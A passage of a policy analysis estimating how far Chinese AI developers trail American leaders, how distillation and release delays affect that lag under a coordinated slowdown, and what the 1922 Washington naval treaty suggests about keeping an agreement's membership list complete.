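Fist and colleagues take their figure for distillation, about seven months, from an American industry estimate, and American developers have an interest in a high figure. Saif Khan, a co-author, told the Hindustan Times that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation, which makes distillation worth somewhat less than three to six months. The published estimates come from a small group of people and don't entirely agree.

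### ChinaTalk's estimate for December 2026

In December 2026 ChinaTalk estimated how far behind Chinese developers would be if they couldn't follow the leaders closely. It started with the observed lag, which it put at six to seven months, and added about 6.5 months for the time that followers gain from the leaders, for a total of 13 to 14 months. This fits the 13 months that the institute derived from compute, but it is only a weak check because ChinaTalk took the 6.5 months from the institute.

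ChinaTalk suggests that X may be somewhat larger, since drafting includes more than distillation. It also adds two months to the lag because American companies hold finished models back for longer. The headline figures leave out both corrections, and the agreement would not hold if they were included. If compute alone gives a lead of 13 months and the true lag is nine, distillation and everything else that helps the followers account for only four months. Either the compute advantage is worth more than 13 months, or followers gain less from the leaders than ChinaTalk estimates.

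### A year at half speed

If progress is measured in months at the old speed, members of an agreement who halve their speed for a year gain six months. A follower starts 6.5 months behind.

If the follower is independent, it keeps its old speed and gains twelve months' worth, so it finishes the year half a month behind.

Now suppose the follower would be 13 months behind without copying, and copying halves that gap. During the year, the follower's own work reduces the 13 months to seven. Copying halves that too, so the follower finishes 3.5 months behind.

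The table repeats the example with a starting lag of four months, the average for open-weight models in early 2026.

| Follower | Starting lag | After a year | Draws level if the slowdown continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6.5 months | 0.5 months behind | after 13 months |
| Copying closes half the gap | 6.5 months | 3.5 months behind | after 26 months |
| Independent | 4 months | 2 months ahead | after 8 months |
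| Copying closes half the gap | 4 months | 1 month behind | after 16 months |

With the shorter lag, the follower's dependence decides who is ahead at the end of the year. In general,

lag after t months = G − (1 − s)(1 − d)t,

where G is the starting lag, s is the members' new speed as a share of the old one, and d is the share of the gap that copying closes. For a four-month lag and a year at half speed, the lag reaches zero when d is one third. A follower that depends on the leaders less than that overtakes them within the year, and one that depends on them more does not. The evidence on distillation is too thin to say with confidence on which side of one third a real follower falls.

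The form of the dependence matters as much as its size. If copying always recovered 6.5 months, whatever the gap, the follower in the first example would reduce its own gap from 13 months to seven and finish only half a month behind, just like an independent one. Copying couldn't keep recovering that much for long, because a follower has nothing to copy from a leader it has caught. But it could recover roughly that much for the first few months, while the follower was still learning from models released before the slowdown.

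The example also assumes that the follower's own work can advance as fast as the leaders' used to. A follower that could manage less than half that speed by itself would never overtake members moving at half speed, but it would eventually overtake members that stopped.

### If leaders limit compute or automated research

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of American slowdown. In one, developers restrict what goes into their research, either by using less compute or by limiting how much of it AI systems may do. ChinaTalk expects this to erase a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

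By the institute's figures, leaders who gave up half their compute would still have eight times as much as the followers. Their lead without distillation would fall only from 13 months to 9.75, because capability rises slowly with compute. Giving up three quarters would reduce it to 6.5 months. If distillation closed half the gap each time, the lead that outsiders observed would fall from 6.5 months to about 4.9 with the smaller cut and 3.3 with the larger.

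These estimates assume a single cut, after which compute grows equally fast on both sides. A fixed ceiling would shrink the lead further. Without distillation, the lead would fall by another 3.25 months each time the followers doubled their compute, until after four doublings they had as much compute as the leaders had at the start.

The leaders would still own the chips, however. Fist and colleagues propose that "pacing" should mean moving compute and staff from the riskiest automated research to safety work or serving customers. A company could move them back if a follower came too close to catching up, whereas a navy could not recover battleships it had scrapped.

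A limit on automated research is harder to put into the formula, because nobody knows how much that research speeds up progress. In August 2026, Fist and colleagues found the evidence mixed. Anthropic's tests put its Mythos models on a steeper trend than earlier ones, while Epoch AI's index showed no recent acceleration. If there has been little acceleration, the limit would slow the leaders only slightly at first, and more as their systems improved.

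Followers may also be strongest in this area. AI research is mostly software work, and ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers have copied the most in coding and come closest to the Americans there. Coding ability is also hard to protect from copying. A developer can hide a model's reasoning, but the customer's computer must receive the model's commands to edit files and run tests, so a distiller can record them and check whether the code works. But the Hindustan Times article reports that researchers at Chinese companies think self-improving AI may need sophisticated infrastructure that distillers don't have.

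### If leaders keep developing but release later

American developers could instead continue at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. This wouldn't slow the frontier, and ChinaTalk thinks American regulation is moving in this direction. It argues that if drafting is worth about six months to Chinese developers, delaying releases by another six months would deprive them of about six months of new models to learn from. It therefore expects the true lead to stay about the same or grow.

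To see how much this depends on the follower, suppose leaders now release models two months after finishing them, and the follower is nine months behind their newest unreleased work. Suppose the leaders then lengthen the release delay from two months to eight, and everyone has time to adjust.

| Follower | True lag | Lag behind released models |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9 months | 1 month |
| Copying closes half the gap to released models | 12 months | 4 months |
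| Always 7 months behind released models | 15 months | 7 months |

The independent follower would seem to have almost caught up, although its true position hadn't changed. Even the follower that gets halfway by copying would look three months closer when it had actually fallen three months further behind. A government relying on public benchmarks could therefore conclude that the delay was letting its rivals catch up, and abandon it for no good reason.

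Delaying a model's release stops only the copying that depends on that release. Researchers would still change jobs and talk to each other, and spies could still steal models. Fist and colleagues say that well-funded state hackers can already steal a model's weights and that AI companies can't yet prevent it. One theft could remove the whole lead, and longer delays would make theft more valuable because the thief would get a model that nobody outside the company could otherwise use.

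ChinaTalk also expects the companies to lose sales, but doubts that all the lost revenue would go to their Chinese competitors. It adds that a government could combine longer delays with limits on compute, so that followers would have fewer new models to copy while the leaders moved more slowly.

### Followers that need the leaders less

Much Chinese progress is original. AI Under Heaven says that Chinese developers lead the world in research on making models more efficient. It cites DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while running. According to Brookings, American researchers recognize the Chinese innovations as genuine. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and that a growing number are staying there to work.

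ChinaTalk replies that developers with little compute have no obvious reason to find better methods faster than those with a lot, an argument it takes from Anson Ho of Epoch AI. It adds that far more innovations have come from the United States. These points are good reason to expect Chinese developers to stay behind while everyone is moving at full speed. They are weaker in a slowdown, because a follower would only have to move faster than leaders that were deliberately holding back.

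The followers also differ from one another. Interconnected criticizes claims that China as a whole is distilling, since Anthropic's February report accused only three of many companies. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the known distillation campaigns probably had very mixed effects. An average for all Chinese developers could therefore mislead the members of an agreement, because the developer most likely to overtake them is the one that depends on them least, perhaps one like ByteDance, which has given up distillation.

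Chinese chip production could also make followers more independent. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is now rewriting its software for Huawei's chips. But 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027. AI Futures Project thinks the compute gap is on track to stay the same, because tighter controls would make Chinese chips less cost-effective even as domestic production grew.

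The supply of American chips could matter more than the slowdown itself. Fist and colleagues estimate that the American advantage over China is 50 to 100 times in producing AI computing power, but about ten times in the computing power each side can use. If the leaders could stop Chinese companies from buying, smuggling and renting American chips, and wait for the chips already in China to wear out, a 50-fold advantage would put them about 18 months ahead by the institute's formula. They could then give up three quarters of their compute and still be almost 12 months ahead, without accounting for distillation.

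Publication also helps followers, and a slowdown might lead to more of it. Fist and colleagues want American developers to publish more about how capabilities grow and how much of their research is done by AI systems. They think the leading companies in both countries already know most of this, so publishing it should hardly affect the balance. They would still keep specific breakthroughs secret.

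AI-assisted research should widen the leaders' lead if they are free to use their extra compute for it. But Wildeford and Bearman argue in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that a follower can also use the capabilities it has distilled to develop its next models, so that one round of copying helps with the next. Suppose this made the follower's own work 50% faster while the members of the agreement worked at half speed for a year. If both followers started 6.5 months behind, the one that relies on copying for half the gap would finish half a month behind instead of 3.5 months, and the independent one would finish 5.5 months ahead.

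## Treaty texts and present agreements: how long a list of members stays complete

The naval treaty of 1922 had no procedure for adding a sixth member, and there was little need for one for thirteen years, until a German yard laid the keel of *Gneisenau* in May 1935. By contrast, a list of the leading AI companies made on 1 January 2025 would have been missing a competitor within three weeks.

### What members could sell to outsiders

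The treaty let its members build battleships for other countries, and Article XV limits only the size and guns of each ship. In the American text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), a warship built for a "non-Contracting Power" must stay within the limits for the members' own ships of the same type, which for a capital ship are 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. The ceilings on total tonnage apply only to the five members, and no article limits how many such ships an outsider could order, so Brazil could lawfully have ordered ten from Armstrong if it had had the money.

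Outsiders could order capital ships from members' yards throughout the ten years in which members had agreed to lay down almost none of their own. One such order would have brought Britain's idle turret works back into use. Only the rule on aircraft carriers was stricter for outsiders. A member could build two of 33,000 tons for itself, but none of more than 27,000 tons for anyone else.

Under Article XVI, a member building a warship for an outsider had to promptly tell the other members the dates of the contract signing and the keel laying. It also had to report the ship's displacement, length, beam, draught and completion date, but not its guns or armour. Capital ships took two to four years to build, so the other members would have had plenty of warning.

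Both articles cover only whole ships built in a member's yard. They don't mention guns, mountings, armour or plans supplied to an outsider building a ship at home. Spain had acquired its dreadnoughts this way, building them at home with foreign parts and plans. Read literally, the articles would have let a member sell an outsider an 18-inch gun for a hull built in somebody else's yard. This was a large gap, because guns, mountings and armour were harder to make than the hull.

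Article XVII was a response to Britain's seizure of the Ottoman ships in 1914. It barred a member at war from using as a warship any vessel that its yards were building for another power or had built but not yet delivered. Article XXII let a member at war suspend most of the treaty, but not this rule. The rule also prevented members from building extra ships under foreign names and taking them over when war began. It gave foreign buyers only partial protection, since a member could still refuse to hand over a finished ship.

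Article XVIII forbids members to pass their own warships to any foreign navy "by gift, sale or any mode of transfer". This rule would have stopped the United States from selling two old battleships to Greece in 1914 and Britain from returning *Almirante Latorre* to Chile in 1920. The treaty also left the United States, Britain and Japan with many ships they could not keep, and they had eighteen months from its entry into force to sink or scrap nearly all of these ships. Without these rules, they could have sold off dreadnoughts cheaply when few states could afford new ones. Article XVIII therefore probably did more than the other three to keep outsiders from acquiring battleships.

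### Why the naval list held until 1935

No outsider ordered a battleship from a member while the treaty was in force, although Article XV allowed it. The most likely reason is cost, which had worried even Britain. Of the states that might have built their own, Austria-Hungary no longer existed, Russia's industry was in ruins, and the Treaty of Versailles restricted Germany.

Versailles was probably the most important of these causes, because Germany returned to battleship building so quickly once it stopped observing the limits. After *Gneisenau*, it laid down *Bismarck* in July 1936, before the Washington treaty expired at the end of that year. The list had already been incomplete since *Deutschland* entered service in 1933, because its 11-inch guns made it a capital ship under the treaty's definition.

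The Washington treaty gave its members no way to stop Germany, which had not signed it and was building ships in its own yards. Under Article XXI, a member could ask for a conference to reconsider the treaty, but only with the other members. Britain instead signed a separate agreement with Germany in June 1935, which allowed the German fleet up to 35% of British tonnage.

So the list held mostly because of an earlier treaty, the collapse of two empires and the price of battleships. Articles XV to XVIII helped, chiefly by keeping used ships off the market. These causes all acted at the same time, so historians can't measure how much each contributed. The thirteen years the list lasted may also make the treaty's design look sturdier than it was, because Japan gave notice in December 1934 and, under Article XXIII, this ended the treaty for all five members two years later.

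### The six companies in the White House accord

AI's closest equivalent to a treaty's list of members is the list of signatories to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). President Trump and executives of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

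The accord is voluntary and one page long. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company agrees to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the controls, work with an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it establishes no common auditor or single method of testing. The accord also doesn't limit what anyone may build, so it resembles the 1922 treaty only in having a fixed set of members.

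Membership seems to have depended partly on who was at the White House and willing to sign. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cites reports that Meta's chief executive proposed the accord at a state dinner for Chinese leader Xi Jinping and then drafted it. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but didn't sign. So the accord includes the main designer of AI chips but not two of the largest companies that rent them out.

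Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers with the strongest closed models, both signed the accord. Its list of leading closed-model developers still looked complete in late November, when the best Chinese model was far behind. None of the leading open-weight developers signed. Xiaomi, Zhipu and Moonshot had the strongest open models, with DeepSeek some way behind. All four are Chinese, so nobody would have expected them to sign a document at the White House.

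An earlier set of American promises shows how such lists become outdated. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies followed in September, and The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* names them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Several of these fifteen companies never tried to build a frontier model, and Inflection gave up competing within eight months of signing. Only five of the fifteen signed the 2026 accord. The sixth signatory, xAI, an American company that soon became important, was only a few months old in the summer of 2023 and appeared on neither list.

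The people who sign an agreement can also leave their jobs. Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia but had resigned as its chief executive by November, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### Agreements made since October 2026

None of the agreements that governments have announced since October 2026 limits how capable an AI model may be or how much compute a developer may use.

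Of the present agreements, only the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November has a proper list of members. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists the signatories as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They promise to protect the supply chains behind AI and to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative that six countries launched in December 2025.

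News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign a week later. If they did, the group has grown from six to fourteen in a year, which suggests that a list can grow quickly when members give up little to join. But the first ten signatories did not include Taiwan or the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based.

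Agreements between the United States and China matter more, because nearly all the leading developers are in those two countries. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. VOA reported that the channel was not yet operating in mid-November. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen that week and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

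Trump then told reporters that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ notes that nobody has explained what they would be or when negotiations would start. A day earlier, Trump had told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed any form of "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Accepting limits on both countries' models would seem to require him to drop that position.

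The US Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which, according to Crowell & Moring, includes many of the accord's principles. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February 2027. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a new public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

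### A list from January 2025

The accord is too recent to show how quickly a list of members goes out of date, so the table uses a hypothetical agreement dated 1 January 2025. Its members are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, the companies that had recently been at or near the top. The table shows which other companies became competitive afterwards, by the same six-month test used for the entry times of AI companies.

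| Developer not on the list | First competitive model | Time after 1 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1, January 2025 | 19 days |
| xAI | Grok 3, February 2025 | under 2 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | about 7 months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | about 13 months |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.2, June 2026 (borderline) | about 17 months |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, September 2026 (borderline) | about 20 months |

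Within 21 months the list would have been missing six competitors, more than the four it named. That count depends on close judgments. A well-informed drafter might have included DeepSeek, which had released V3 in the last week of December, and xAI, which already had a great deal of money and compute. If we don't count those two or the two borderline cases, only Alibaba and Moonshot would be missing. Meta, one of the four members, also fell behind until April 2026.

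All six missing developers already had teams at work when the list was made. Among the start-ups founded after that date that have scores, Thinking Machines is the best funded, and it had produced nothing competitive by late November 2026. This fits the 18 to 41 months that successful AI companies took to enter when they started from scratch. A list of everyone who was seriously trying in January 2025, rather than everyone who had succeeded, might therefore have stayed complete for about two years. But it would have had many more names, including companies like 01.AI that were about to give up, and each extra member makes an agreement harder to reach.

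A list of countries would have stayed complete even longer. Of the ten developers, five are American and five are Chinese, so a treaty between the United States and China could have covered all of them from the first day. The members of the 1922 treaty were states, and Article V applied to any ship built "within the jurisdiction" of one of them, so it covered shipyards that did not yet exist. A company's promise covers only that company, so it does not bind a rival founded by former employees.

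This advantage holds only if the governments enforce the treaty at home and the next competitor is in a country that signed. The United Arab Emirates and France have both had ambitious developers, though none has recently come close to the leaders.

### Four designs and the newcomers they miss

Agreements can deal with newcomers in at least four ways. The table gives a newcomer that each design would miss.

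| Design | How a newcomer comes under it | Example it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Named members | the members agree to add it | DeepSeek, 19 days after the list of January 2025 |
| Thresholds of compute or revenue | automatically, on crossing the threshold | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, trained with 5.8 × 10^24 operations |
| Duties on chip and cloud suppliers | a supplier has to report or refuse its order | a company running Kimi K3 on one rented server |
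| Scheduled review with accession | at the next review, if it agrees to join | Moonshot for most of 2026, if the review took place on 1 January |

When a treaty names its members, everyone knows who has agreed to what. Such a treaty can also be negotiated quickly. The Washington conference opened on 12 November 1921, and its treaty was ready to sign 86 days later. But the treaty did not take effect until the last ratifications on 17 August 1923, more than 18 months after the signing. On the same timetable, the agreement of January 2025 would have taken effect in July 2026, by which time five of the six missing developers were already competing.

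Members may also prefer to keep newcomers out. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord's text: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion piece, argues that such laws would let the six companies write the rules for everyone else. The six already have safety teams and outside evaluations, whereas smaller and open-weight developers would have to pay to set them up. That could well hurt a small research group but would hardly stop a serious rival, since an auditor and a board committee cost little compared with a training run of hundreds of millions of dollars. Members also face a legal risk if they do more than set standards. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

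Laws that use thresholds can cover newcomers without any negotiation. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, unless the developer shows otherwise. California's threshold is ten times higher, with extra duties for frontier developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's law on frontier developers, SB 315, adds safety audits.

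The trouble with a compute threshold is that developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability. Suppose the amount halves every h months. A capability that took C operations when a developer first reached it then falls below a threshold of T operations after

h × log₂(C / T) months.

If h is eight months, for illustration, a model below California's threshold would match Grok 4, which used an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, after about 19 months, and one below the European threshold would match it after about 45. But Kimi K2.5, which falls below both thresholds, matched Grok 4's score after half a year. This is only one pair of models, but the formula also leaves out what followers learn from leaders, so it will tend to overestimate how long they need to catch up. The European Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, but it has to notice the model first,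 and by then people may already have downloaded it.

Lowering the compute threshold would bring in many harmless models such as Falcon-180B, which used a lot of compute but gained little capability from it. A revenue threshold makes sense for sparing small firms paperwork, but newcomers usually have little revenue, so it would miss a well-funded start-up like Thinking Machines for as long as investors covered its expenses.

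The third design puts the duties on suppliers of chips or computing time. Article XVI similarly relied on the shipbuilder's government, rather than the buyer, to report an order. An AI developer needs chips before it can train anything, so a supplier may notice a newcomer months before its first model appears. There are also far fewer suppliers than possible developers. The American rule of November 2026 on rented chips partly follows this design.

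The rule's coverage depends on where a developer has its headquarters, so it would miss an unexpected competitor in France or India. It also can't cover training in China on Huawei's chips. Followers that distil or use better methods can do more with computing power below the threshold. Using a finished model doesn't require a large cluster either. The eight-chip server that can hold Kimi K3 has a small fraction of the computing power that would require a licence, so a supplier would have no reason to report the customer.

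Supplier duties cover the scarce components of AI but don't track the finished product, which costs nothing to copy. The 1922 treaty had the opposite weakness, since it regulated finished ships but not their scarcest parts.

The fourth design schedules regular reviews and lets newcomers join. The Washington treaty scheduled a conference after eight years but had no accession clause. If the first review of the January 2025 list had come after eight years, the six missing developers would have competed outside it for about seven years on average. Annual reviews would have cut the average to about eight months, and quarterly reviews to about a month and a half. These figures assume that each newcomer joined at the first review after it became competitive.

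A newcomer might well refuse to join, because it would give up the chance to overtake members that had agreed to hold back. If the members set quotas according to what each already had, it would also have a reason to build as much as possible before joining. The 1922 ratios roughly followed existing fleets, and Japan's ceiling, for example, was only slightly above the tonnage it already had. To attract newcomers, the members would have to offer something that outsiders could not get, such as access to chips.

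The London naval treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan, but each could exceed its limit if new building by a power outside those limits threatened its security. The other two could then exceed theirs. A clause like this makes signing safer for members, but if a newcomer triggers it, the arms race restarts. In AI, members would also need a reliable measurement of how far behind the outsider was, and published estimates differ by months.

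Combining the designs would help because their weaknesses differ. A treaty between states could cover new companies automatically, chip suppliers could give early warning of large training runs, and frequent reviews could lower a compute threshold as methods improved. None of these measures would recover a model that people had already downloaded.

### When a short list would be enough

If the danger comes only from models better than any that exist, an agreement doesn't need to include everyone who can build a good model. Only American companies have led since 2023, and if they slowed down, the companies behind them would probably slow somewhat too. A short list of American companies might then stay complete for a year or more, which is long enough to be useful, and far fewer parties would have to agree.

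The case is much weaker if the leaders have already reached the level at which a dangerous capability appears. Zhipu signed nothing, and its open-weight GLM-5.3, which could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, was little more than half a year behind the best closed models at hacking. If the six companies in the White House accord had agreed to withhold that ability as soon as they had it, they would have gained about half a year at best, or perhaps a little more because followers would have had no model to copy.

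Battleships were easier to control in this respect because their value was mostly relative. A navy with two old dreadnoughts was little threat to a fleet with ten new ones, so the five powers could ignore a weak entrant. Some AI dangers are also relative, such as the military advantage one country might gain from much better models, and an agreement among a few members could deal with those similarly. But a criminal with a hacking model only needs to beat a victim's defences, and better models elsewhere make little difference unless defenders use them to find and repair flaws before the weaker model becomes available.

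The timing of an agreement therefore matters as much as its membership. A short list of members is most useful before any of them has built the dangerous model, because followers then have no model to distil and no proof that one can be built. But developers often learn what a model can do only by training and testing it. The accord's controls apply during training and deployment, and it does not require a company to stop before training begins.
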